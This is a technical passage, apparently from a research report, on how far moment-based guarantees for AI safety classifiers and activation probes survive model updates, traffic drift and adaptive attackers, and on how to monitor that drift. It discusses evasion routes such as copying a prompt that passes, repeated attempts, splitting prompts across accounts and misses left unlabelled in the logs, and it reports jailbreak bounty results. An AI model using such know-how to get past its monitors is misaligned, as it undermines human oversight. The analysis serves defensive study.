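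If an MRC gave the first feature a weight of size 0.5 under each label, the change would add about 47 percentage points to its error bound. Features that seem more general are safer, but less so than one might hope. Condrey added vocabulary measures that apply to any text, such as the share of words that occur only once. They improved the classifier's score by 0.17 on the validation data but by less than 0.01 on the test data.

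Another task in the competition was to judge whether an AI model's reasoning was safe. The reasoning averaged between 8,000 and 12,000 characters in the training data but only 424 in the test data, which also covered more than 15 languages. A fine-tuned classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.83 on validation data to 0.45 on the test data. Any uncertainty set that constrained average length to within a realistic tolerance would have excluded this test data.

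*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a similar drop between prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. One filter, Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% accuracy, while another, Granite Guardian, lost only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some filters were trained on the public prompts. If so, the 91.0% was too high, and drift explains less of the gap than it seems to.

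Much smaller changes matter when the threshold has to meet a strict target. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds for probes on AI agents so that 10% of benign cases would raise an alarm. On test data from the same benchmark and model, 18.7% to 20.0% did. If benign scores are normally distributed, a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations in their mean could explain this, although sampling error in the thresholds may have contributed.

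### Changes to the model underneath

Replacing the language model can disrupt a filter that reads its activations, even when traffic stays the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from embeddings (here, activation vectors scaled to length 1), then perturbed the embeddings to simulate a model update.

According to the paper, a disturbance of size 0.02, or about 1 degree, cut the classifier's AUROC from 85% to 50%. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

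The appendix describes a much larger perturbation, in which independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is added to each of 896 coordinates. The total length of that noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with an embedding of length 1. Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle between the old and new vectors is about 31 degrees.

An angle of about 1 degree does fit a second kind of drift in the paper, which moves every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction. This changes every score by almost the same amount, so it should leave the AUROC nearly unchanged. But Sahoo and colleagues report that the AUROC fell to around 50% under every kind of drift at the largest sizes they tried. For this second kind, that result is hard to reconcile with the formula.

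The random noise adds 0.0004 to the variance in every direction before the embeddings are rescaled to length 1. If each class had a variance of only 0.0001 in the direction the filter uses, that variance would grow fivefold. A separation of 2.24 would then shrink to 1, and the MPM bound would rise from 16.7% to 50%. Small noise in each coordinate can therefore be a serious problem for a filter that relies on directions in which each class varies little.

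Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently, and they say the size of the drift in production is unknown. Later studies measured some of this drift.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) studied the smallest changes, those from running the same model with a different batch size or number format. In one common format, changing the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length, or roughly half a degree. Across all the changes, probe accuracy on prompts never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. These probes detected sentiment and spam, but the result makes it doubtful that a disturbance of 1 degree is generally enough to destroy a probe.

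Real updates to a model's weights have a larger effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two open models, then kept the probes fixed while the models underwent twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 5 percentage points or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. AUROC fell most for probes that detect personal information and least for those that detect refusals. Retraining the probes on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but in a somewhat different direction.

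*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) comes closest to testing the drifted bound, because Shire and Kim measured the means and standard deviations. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. They tested some updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests.

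The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. Harmful prompts still scored higher than benign ones, but the scores of both classes had shifted relative to the fixed threshold.

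Eight of the ten increases came from the first half of the study, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. Most updates in the second half were between chat models, which is closer to what an operator would face. Shire and Kim caution that the input format also differed between the halves, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

They then checked whether the two moments explained the change. For each update, they shifted and stretched the benign prompts' old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many crossed the threshold. This estimate matched the actual change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests at various layers. It did so in 17 of the 22 tests where the rate had clearly moved. Shifting the scores without stretching them matched only 9 of those 22, so the standard deviation matters as well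 as the mean. The calculation uses the new moments of the same prompts, so it can explain the change only after the fact.

The MPM's guarantee covers any change in the shape of the distribution, as long as the mean and variance stay fixed. In most of these updates, the mean and variance moved while the shape stayed roughly the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The bound is loose, which helps a little. If the benign scores in the Mistral-7B test were bell-shaped, the 1% threshold was 2.3 standard deviations above their mean, and the moment bound was 15.6%. The actual false-alarm rate after the update was 15.12%, just below that. But the bound for the new moments is 48%, and neither bound would have been much use to an operator who wanted 1% false alarms.

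The one large fall in false positives came with a loss of detection. When version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. If the scores are bell-shaped, the mean score of harmful prompts fell from 0.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.35 below it. The moment bound on missed attacks was already weak before the update, at 71%, and afterwards it guaranteed nothing.

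The total movement of the activations is a poor guide to the damage. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the base Mistral-7B model themselves. After 25 steps of general instruction training, the mean activation of benign prompts had moved by a total of 29 standard deviations across its 4,096 coordinates, but by only about 0.04 along the direction the probe reads. The same number of steps on a safety dataset moved it by 51 in total and by about 2 along the probe's direction. At one layer, the probe then flagged 21 times as many benign prompts as intended. Training a model to be safer can disrupt the safety filter more than other training, probably because safety training and the filter involve the same features of the activations.

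## What users who adapt to the filter do to the guarantee

Minimax training assumes that the developer commits to a filter first and that an opponent then picks the traffic, knowing every weight and the exact threshold. This order is the best argument for using such a filter against people who adapt to it. In the running example, even if users read the rule "flag a prompt when 4z₁ + z₂ is at least 10" and planned around it, the filter would still miss at most one sixth of harmful prompts, provided those prompts kept their mean and covariance.

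### An opponent who moves second

An ordinary test result gives no such protection. If a filter misses 1% of held-out harmful prompts and users learn which kinds it misses, they can send only those. The MPM's bound applies to each day's traffic separately, so it holds however often users change tactics, as long as each day's traffic stays within the set.

Lanckriet and colleagues fix the boundary before they take the worst case over distributions, and Mazuelas and colleagues set up the MRC in the same order. For the randomised MRC, an opponent gains nothing by seeing the filter before choosing the traffic. The error bound in the one-feature example was 11%. An opponent who had to choose the traffic first could still reach it by giving 78% of prompts perfect scores and making the other 22% identical prompts that score zero, half of them harmful. No filter can tell identical prompts apart,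 so every filter would err on at least 11% of this traffic.

Knowing the rule does help against the deterministic version, whose error rate the opponent can push close to 22%.

### Who keeps the moments fixed

In a moment-based set, an opponent who gets one harmful prompt past the filter has to offset it with others. In the running example, the average squared distance of harmful scores from 22 is 24. A prompt that the filter misses scores below 10, so its squared distance is more than 144, which is six times the average. Five other prompts then have to score almost exactly 22 to bring the average back down.

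At least κ² harmful prompts must fail for each one that passes, so the certificate 1/(1 + κ²) caps the share of harmful traffic that gets through. Here the cap is one sixth.

Real attackers have no reason to respect this constraint. An attacker who found a prompt that passes would have to send five more that look worse than the average harmful prompt to keep the mean at 20, and nothing in a deployed system makes them do this. The moments describe past prompts, many of them from people who had never encountered this filter.

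Suppose one user finds a prompt that scores 9 and others copy it, while the remaining harmful prompts keep their old mean, variance and bell-curve shape.

| Copies as a share of harmful prompts | Mean score | Variance | Moment bound for the new traffic | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 19.5 | 24.7 | 21.7% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 17.8 | 35.4 | 36.8% | 21.0% |
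| 50% | 14.5 | 40.3 | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 90% | 10.1 | 12.9 | 99.9% | 90.1% |

The original certificate stops applying as soon as the moments change. Once copies make up about 16% of harmful prompts, the share of harmful prompts that passes the filter exceeds the certificate's 16.7% cap, and it approaches 100% as copying continues.

This may take very few people. If 10 prompts in 100,000 are harmful, a service that handles a million prompts a day receives about 100 harmful ones, and adding 19 copies to those is enough to break the cap. Shifting the benign class by the same proportion would take around 190,000 prompts. A few users could therefore disturb the bound on missed attacks much more easily than the bound on false positives.

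A developer could count each distinct prompt only once. One new prompt among a hundred barely changes the moments, so the certificate would still nearly hold. But it would limit only the share of distinct harmful prompts that pass the filter, and the harm depends on how often people use those prompts.

The MRC has the opposite problem, because its moments describe all traffic together. Suppose attackers add 100 harmful prompts to those 100,000, and all of them pass the filter. The average of any feature between −1 and 1 then moves by at most about 0.002, well inside a tolerance of 0.02. If the old averages were near the middle of their ranges, the traffic stays in the uncertainty set and the bound on overall error still holds, but at least 100 of the 110 harmful prompts get through.

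### Ten attempts instead of one

Even while the moments hold, the bound describes one prompt drawn at random from the harmful class. A person who wants a harmful answer can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If each attempt passes with probability one sixth, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 84\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for other pass rates, with the separation an MPM needs to certify each one.

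| Chance that one attempt passes | Separation needed | Success in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 2.2 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are not independent. If one sixth of users always pass and the rest never do, the chance that a user passes at least once in ten attempts is still only one sixth. But if users learn from each refusal, the chance can be much higher than the 84% for independent attempts. Without an assumption about how attempts are related, the only limit on this chance is the number of attempts multiplied by the pass rate. For ten attempts at one sixth each, that limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

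Randomised decisions are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. The harmful prompt that passes the one-feature MRC one time in five would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A system could remember its first random decision and apply it to exact repeats, but this wouldn't cover similar prompts.

On the other hand, randomising makes a shared prompt less reliable. If a harmful prompt scores −0.05, just below zero, the deterministic filter lets it through for everyone who copies it, while the randomised filter blocks it 47.5% of the time. That helps only if users can't try again, since at least one of two attempts would succeed 77% of the time.

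Account limits are a more direct remedy. If the operator suspends an account after its third blocked prompt, a user whose prompts each have a one-in-six chance of passing has a 42% chance of getting one through before suspension. With a 1% pass rate, that chance falls to 3%. These chances are per account, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get another account. The limit also doesn't stop people from copying a prompt that already passes, because the filter never blocks it.

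Suspensions affect benign users too. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 benign prompts has about a 1.4% chance of three or more false alarms, if the false alarms are independent. The chance is probably much higher for a biologist or a security engineer, whose ordinary work prompts resemble those the filter is designed to detect.

### Retraining against users who respond

Developers can retrain the filter as users adapt, but users can then adapt to the new filter. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this loop in general in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it changes the data it is about. One of their examples is a bank that charges borrowers more interest because it predicts they are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

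Their main device is the distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For a filter, θ would be the weights and threshold, and D(θ) the traffic that arrives once users have responded to them. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk, the model's average loss ℓ on the data it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

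A moment-based certificate is valid when D(θ) lies inside the uncertainty set for the filter the developer deploys. Minimax training does not require knowing the map D, but it relies on users' responses staying inside a set the developer chose before seeing those responses.

Perdomo and colleagues ask when repeated retraining converges. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

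The running example can show how useful stability is. Suppose that after each deployment, users move the mean harmful score to halfway between its original value of 20 and the current threshold. The variances and the benign class stay the same. The developer then retrains, which puts the threshold midway between the class means.

| Round | Threshold | Certified bound | Harmful mean after users respond | Bound on misses after they respond |
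|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.7% | 15 | 44.4% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 26.2% | 13.75 | 33.9% |
| 3 | 6.88 | 29.7% | 13.44 | 31.7% |
| Limit | 6.67 | 31.0% | 13.33 | 31.0% |

Each certificate is too optimistic until the process settles. The final certificate is correct, but the certified bound has by then risen from 16.7% to 31.0%. If users moved 90% of the way to the threshold instead of half, retraining would still converge, but the certified bound would be about 86%, so the filter could be stable yet nearly useless.

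In this example, the stable threshold is also the best one, given how users respond. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ and give conditions under which they are close.

Their convergence theorem needs a smooth and strongly convex loss, and it needs users to respond gradually. The second condition limits how far the distribution can move when the model changes:

$$W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

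W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining may never converge if ε is too large or any of the other conditions fails.

Shared prompts could easily violate the condition on users. A prompt that scores 9 passes at a threshold of 9.1 but fails at 8.9. If many people copy that prompt, a tiny change in the threshold could send a large share of harmful traffic elsewhere.

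Newer results remove this condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms, which update the model as data arrives, converges to stability for any distribution map. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives an algorithmic result for convex losses that holds even when the map is discontinuous.

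The MRC's training objective is built from a loss that is convex in the weights, so results like these may apply to it. At a stable point, an MRC's certificate would hold for the traffic that users send in response to the filter. But the certified error at a stable point can still be high, as the 86% example shows.

### Harmful prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Retraining assumes that harmful and benign prompts still differ in some way a filter can detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this assumption can fail for some language models.

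Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before the model does. For any source of varied innocent prompts, they construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts that work on it. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The model runs long enough to solve them, but the filter doesn't.

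The theorem implies that the two classes have practically equal means on any feature between 0 and 1 that a fast filter can compute. If a filter flagged each prompt with probability equal to its feature value, the share of each class it flagged would be that class's mean. A noticeable difference between the means would therefore distinguish the classes, which the theorem rules out. Because the means are practically equal, the separation is close to zero and an MPM can guarantee nothing useful. Any fast filter that flags one innocent prompt in 2,000 would also flag only about one in 2,000 of these harmful ones.

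The theorem shows that for some models, attackers could give harmful prompts the same moments as innocent ones. This doesn't contradict the MPM's bound, which applies only while harmful prompts keep the moments they had in training.

How far this applies to real systems depends on two assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved, and the filter must be much faster than the model, as filters usually are. The theorem also doesn't show that any existing language model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks.

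The filter in the theorem also lacks access to the model's internals, so the theorem doesn't cover probes, which read those internals. This is a reason to prefer probes to fast filters that read only the prompt, though it doesn't prove that a probe would succeed.

Two other theorems cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation. They require the model to cooperate with malicious users, through either a shared secret key or a public key, but they rest on weaker or more standard cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles.

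Filters that read the model's answers face a similar limit. Ball and colleagues construct cases in which even an output filter that runs longer than the model cannot distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. This result matters when harm is hard to judge from the text, as with a complex business plan whose damage appears only when someone carries it out. It has little bearing on answers that an expert could recognise as dangerous at a glance.

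### What people trying to beat real filters achieved

The best evidence on adaptation comes from offering people money to defeat a filter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) tested classifiers that guard one of Anthropic's Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field.

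About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level. However, the prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

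A later version, trained to recognise requests about chemical weapons, was much more practical. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But those attempts were fixed in advance, so the 95% doesn't measure how the filter performs against people who keep adjusting to it.

A public demonstration in February 2025 tested this. Anthropic reports that 339 participants spent around 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

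Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the same filter held on day five and failed on day six. This does not fit the theory of performative prediction, in which deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. Attackers accumulate knowledge, so the distribution depended on time as well as on the filter. Anthropic notes that in real use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness.

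Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems in similar tests, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Test queries | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
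| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest rate of findings, after about 1,736 hours of testing. Its one high-risk finding took 30 hours and did not count as a universal jailbreak. This is a strong practical result for a filter that refuses one request in 2,000, and no moment-based certificate offers a comparable one.

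The rates are based on so few findings that the ranking is less certain than it looks. If findings occur independently, one finding in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. If the first and last systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time.

Each of these rates measures how much searching a particular group of people needed to find a serious weakness, which others can then reuse without repeating the search. None is a worst-case bound, or even an estimate of how many harmful prompts get through. Many queries are steps towards a single attack, and an attack that gets detailed answers to only five of the eight questions doesn't count as high-risk.

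A more capable group of attackers may also succeed where the first one failed. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that their methods did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks on their Gemini probes.

The tests were in some ways harder on the filter than real use. Participants in the public demonstration had an automated grader to tell them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would usually have to follow the instructions to find out. The tests were easier in other ways. Sharma and colleagues note that their participants were only a sample of possible attackers, and that they earned rewards for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had less reason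 to look for stronger attacks.

After Anthropic released Fable 5, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide until the government lifted them 19 days later. Anthropic described the behaviour as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, but still trained a new classifier to block it.

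The new classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would get through is 63%, although Anthropic expects anything that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier.

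## Monitoring and re-estimating the moments after deployment

A developer can keep a moment-based guarantee valid by widening the uncertainty set before deployment, updating it as traffic changes, or monitoring traffic and raising an alarm when it leaves the set. Widening raises the error bound from the first day. Updating requires labels, which are scarcest for the harmful prompts that the filter misses. Alarms can work without labels, but harmful prompts are so rare that even a large change in them barely changes the averages over all traffic.

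### Widening the set in advance

Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, let both the mean and the covariance vary. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are a class's estimated moments, the set contains every distribution of the measurements z that satisfies

$$(\mathbb{E}[z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(z-\hat\mu)(z-\hat\mu)^\top]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma$$

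In any direction, the new mean can lie at most √γ₁ standard deviations from the old one, and the average squared distance from the old mean can be at most γ₂ times the old variance.

For a filter with separation κ, extending the Chebyshev argument to this set gives

$$\Pr(\text{error})\le\frac{\gamma_2-\gamma_1}{\gamma_2+\kappa^2-2\kappa\sqrt{\gamma_1}}$$

as long as √γ₁ is at most γ₂/κ. With γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1, this is the original bound.

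Suppose the developer in the running example wants to cover a shift of half a standard deviation in the mean together with a doubling of the variance. This requires γ₁ = 0.25 and γ₂ = 2.25, which raises the bound from 16.7% to 39.9%. The same bound applies after such a drift, so the developer accepts the higher bound in advance, even if the drift never happens. Similarly, widening the one-feature MRC's tolerance from 0.02 to 0.3 raises its bound from 11% to 25%.

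If both classes have the same γ₁ and γ₂, the best linear filter is still the one with the largest κ, so widening changes the certificate but not which prompts the filter blocks.

*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) compares Delage and Ye's theorem with the bootstrap as ways of choosing γ₁ and γ₂ to cover sampling error with 90% confidence. The bootstrap resamples the data many times to measure how much the estimates vary. The comparison used simulated bell-shaped data with two measurements. The last column here applies the formula above to a filter with κ = 2.24.

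| Examples | Method | γ₁ | γ₂ | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Bootstrap | 0.061 | 1.452 | 26.0% |
| 500 | Bootstrap | 0.012 | 1.154 | 20.2% |
| 100,000 | Bootstrap | 0.00006 | 1.010 | 16.9% |
| 100,000 | Theorem | 0.083 | 5.044 | 56.7% |

With 50,000 examples or fewer, the theorem gave no finite set. The bootstrap set is much tighter, but with 100,000 examples it lets the mean move by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, so almost any drift would push the moments outside it. To cover drift, the developer has to choose γ₁ and γ₂ from experience, perhaps from how far the moments moved in past months, but future changes could be larger.

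The 2014 paper also notes that a set like this is the confidence region of a hypothesis test, meaning it contains the moments that the test would not reject. The same set can therefore be used for monitoring, with an alarm when the moments of new traffic fall outside it. A wider set means fewer alarms but a weaker bound.

### Updating the averages as traffic changes

In *Minimax Classification under Concept Drift with Multidimensional Adaptation and Performance Guarantees*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2022) developed an MRC that updates its uncertainty set after every labelled example. It tracks the average of each feature within each class and estimates the share of each class from the most recent labels.

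In the simplest version, m is the current estimate of one average and s² is the expected squared error of that estimate. When a labelled prompt from the class arrives with feature value φ, the update is

$$k=\frac{s^2}{s^2+r^2},\qquad m\leftarrow m+k(\varphi-m),\qquad s^2\leftarrow(1-k)s^2+q$$

Here r² is the variance of the feature across prompts, and q is the variance of the change in its true average between steps. This is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. More elaborate versions also track how fast each average is changing.

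If the feature has a standard deviation of 0.3 and its true average moves by about 0.01 between one labelled prompt and the next, the standard error settles at about 0.055. More labels don't reduce it further, because old ones go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. At steps with no labelled prompt from the class, the error variance grows by q, so the estimates for harmful prompts get worse while the developer waits for new examples.

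The MRC's bound holds at each step if the tolerances cover the actual errors in the averages. Álvarez and colleagues also show that, with 95% confidence, the total number of mistakes over T prompts exceeds the sum of the individual bounds by at most √(2T ln 20). Divided by T, this margin is 2.4 percentage points after 10,000 prompts and falls below 0.05 points after about 24 million labelled prompts.

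In tests against ten other methods, the deterministic version had the lowest error, or tied for it, on nine of 12 datasets. On email spam, the task most like a safety filter, it was wrong 33.9% of the time. A variant that updated every average at the same rate was wrong 48.4% of the time, so letting some averages change faster than others helped. The researchers could check the bounds at individual points in time only on synthetic data, because the true error rate at each point is unknown for real data.

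These experiments estimate class shares from the last 200 labels, which is too few for a rare class. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, 200 labels contain no harmful prompt 82% of the time. The method then sets every harmful-class average to zero with zero tolerance, which amounts to assuming that no prompts are harmful. A developer would need a far longer window or a separate estimate of the base rate.

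Later work measures how much old data is still worth. *Minimax Forward and Backward Learning of Evolving Tasks with Performance Guarantees* (2023) treats the data as a sequence of tasks, which for a filter could be one per month. For a single feature with variance σ², the effective number of examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n_{\text{new}}+n_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n_{\text{old}}\,d^2}$$

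where d² is the expected squared change in the average between tasks. If σ is 0.3 and d is 0.02, then 1,000 old examples are worth 184 new ones, and no amount of history is worth more than 225. A team that labels 100 harmful prompts a month would level off at an effective 208. Tracking therefore roughly doubles the value of its labels, but cannot make up for a shortage of them.

The 2023 method also uses later tasks to improve the classifiers for earlier ones. That could help a team re-examine last month's traffic, but a live filter has no later data. *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (2025) calculates the effective number of examples when a method learns from both earlier and later tasks, and compares it with that of conventional techniques for changing tasks.

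### Harmful prompts that look benign in the logs

All of these methods need true labels. A safety team usually reviews the prompts its filter flags and treats the rest as benign, so harmful prompts that pass are mislabeled in the logs. The team then estimates the harmful class only from prompts the filter caught.

Suppose the mean score of harmful prompts in the running example falls from 20 to 10, which is the threshold, and the scores keep their spread and bell shape. Half of the harmful prompts now pass the filter. The table compares the developer's estimates from the flagged half with the true values. The last two rows assume that the developer keeps the weights and retrains only the threshold.

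| | Flagged harmful prompts | All harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 13.6 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Retrained threshold | 8.5 | 5 |
| Worst-case bound | 21.8% | 44.4% |

The developer who uses only flagged prompts would set the threshold at 8.5 and certify that at most 21.8% of harmful prompts pass. Retraining helps a little, but the new certificate is wrong. About 37% of harmful prompts would pass, and the correct bound at that threshold is 89.5%. The weekly self-training in *JailbreaksOverTime* ran a similar risk, and worked well only when the detector's own labels were nearly all correct.

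Operators can fix this by labelling a random sample of all traffic, including prompts that passed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a small random sample of delayed labels to compute an upper bound on the current error rate. The bound remains valid however often an operator checks it. The system uses this bound and signs of drift in unlabelled data to choose an intervention within a budget. In simulated streams with delayed labels, it had fewer safety violations and recovered faster than systems that only raised alarms, adapted constantly or retrained on a schedule.

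Random sampling requires many labels when harm is rare. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a team has to label about 100,000 prompts to find 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate their mean score to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. Sampling more heavily near the threshold, and weighting the results to compensate, would reduce the number of labels needed, but it would do little to find harmful prompts with very low scores.

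### Why pooled averages hardly move

An operator without labels can still watch the average score of all traffic. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are harmful, and half of these move 2.24 standard deviations towards the benign class, which takes their mean to the threshold. The overall mean moves by only

$$0.001\times0.5\times2.24\approx0.0011$$

standard deviations. The standard error of an average over n prompts is 1/√n standard deviations, so for this change to equal three standard errors, n has to be about 7 million.

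On a service with a million prompts a day, that takes a week. If scores are bell-shaped, about a quarter of harmful prompts, or roughly 1,800, would pass the filter during that week. The calculation also assumes that benign traffic doesn't change. A drift of 0.0011 standard deviations in the benign mean would look the same, and real benign traffic surely varies by more than that from week to week.

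The number of flagged prompts is a somewhat better statistic to monitor because it depends only on scores above the threshold, where harmful prompts make up a larger share. If scores are bell-shaped, a fall in that number would reach three standard errors after about 2 million prompts.

Grouping by topic can help more. Suppose all the harmful prompts concern one topic that accounts for 1% of traffic. A tenth of the prompts on that topic are then harmful, and the same shift lowers the topic's mean score by half a point. Scores within the topic have a standard deviation of about 7.5, so detecting the change takes about 2,000 prompts on the topic, which arrive within 200,000 prompts of total traffic.

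Grouping prompts by account can expose people whose individual prompts pass. Suppose someone sends 20 prompts, and half are harmful with an average score of 10. The account's mean score is then about 5. If benign prompts are independent, the mean scores of benign accounts with 20 prompts are centered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so this account is about five standard deviations above them. Grouping has the same drawbacks as suspending accounts. It would catch some benign specialists, and attackers can spread their prompts across several accounts.

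An account's false positive rate also depends on how the scores of its items are combined. Gao calculates that if one alarm is enough to trigger action against an account, a false positive rate of 5% per item becomes 40% over ten independent items. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 5% of benign accounts trigger an alarm, an operator needs at least 59 independent benign accounts for calibration. By the same formula, a limit of 0.05% requires about 6,000 accounts.

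### Alarms on real safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested alarms of this kind on four safety classifiers. Two were small models based on DeBERTa, a text encoder, and two were larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, Singlish versions of them, known jailbreaks or prompts with adversarial suffixes. Combining the four classifiers with five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 tests.

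The monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two samples in the share of scores below any given value. Unlike a check on means and variances, the KS statistic responds to any change in the shape of the score distribution.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 tests and detected the shift properly in 86.8% of them, with an average delay of 39.7 prompts for the shorter window. In the remaining tests, the alarm came too early or also occurred in a matching stream with no shift.

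These shifts were very large. Most replaced benign prompts with harmful ones, so harmful prompts went from almost none of the traffic to almost all of it. Leong notes that the tests therefore show whether monitoring detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. In the dilution example, by contrast, the prompts that change make up only 0.05% of traffic.

A separate simulation mixed shifted prompts into normal traffic. To detect the change 80% of the time, the KS monitor needed shifted prompts to make up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. That 4% is still 80 times the share in the dilution example.

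False alarms would also be a problem at scale. On streams of 500 benign prompts with no shift, the rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the classifiers. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so the same rates would produce about 40 to 190 false alarms a day.

When Leong mixed benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative mixture brought it down to 2.6%. CUSUM gave false alarms on every stream in one run of the experiment and showed almost no increase in another, so its performance on mixed traffic is unclear.

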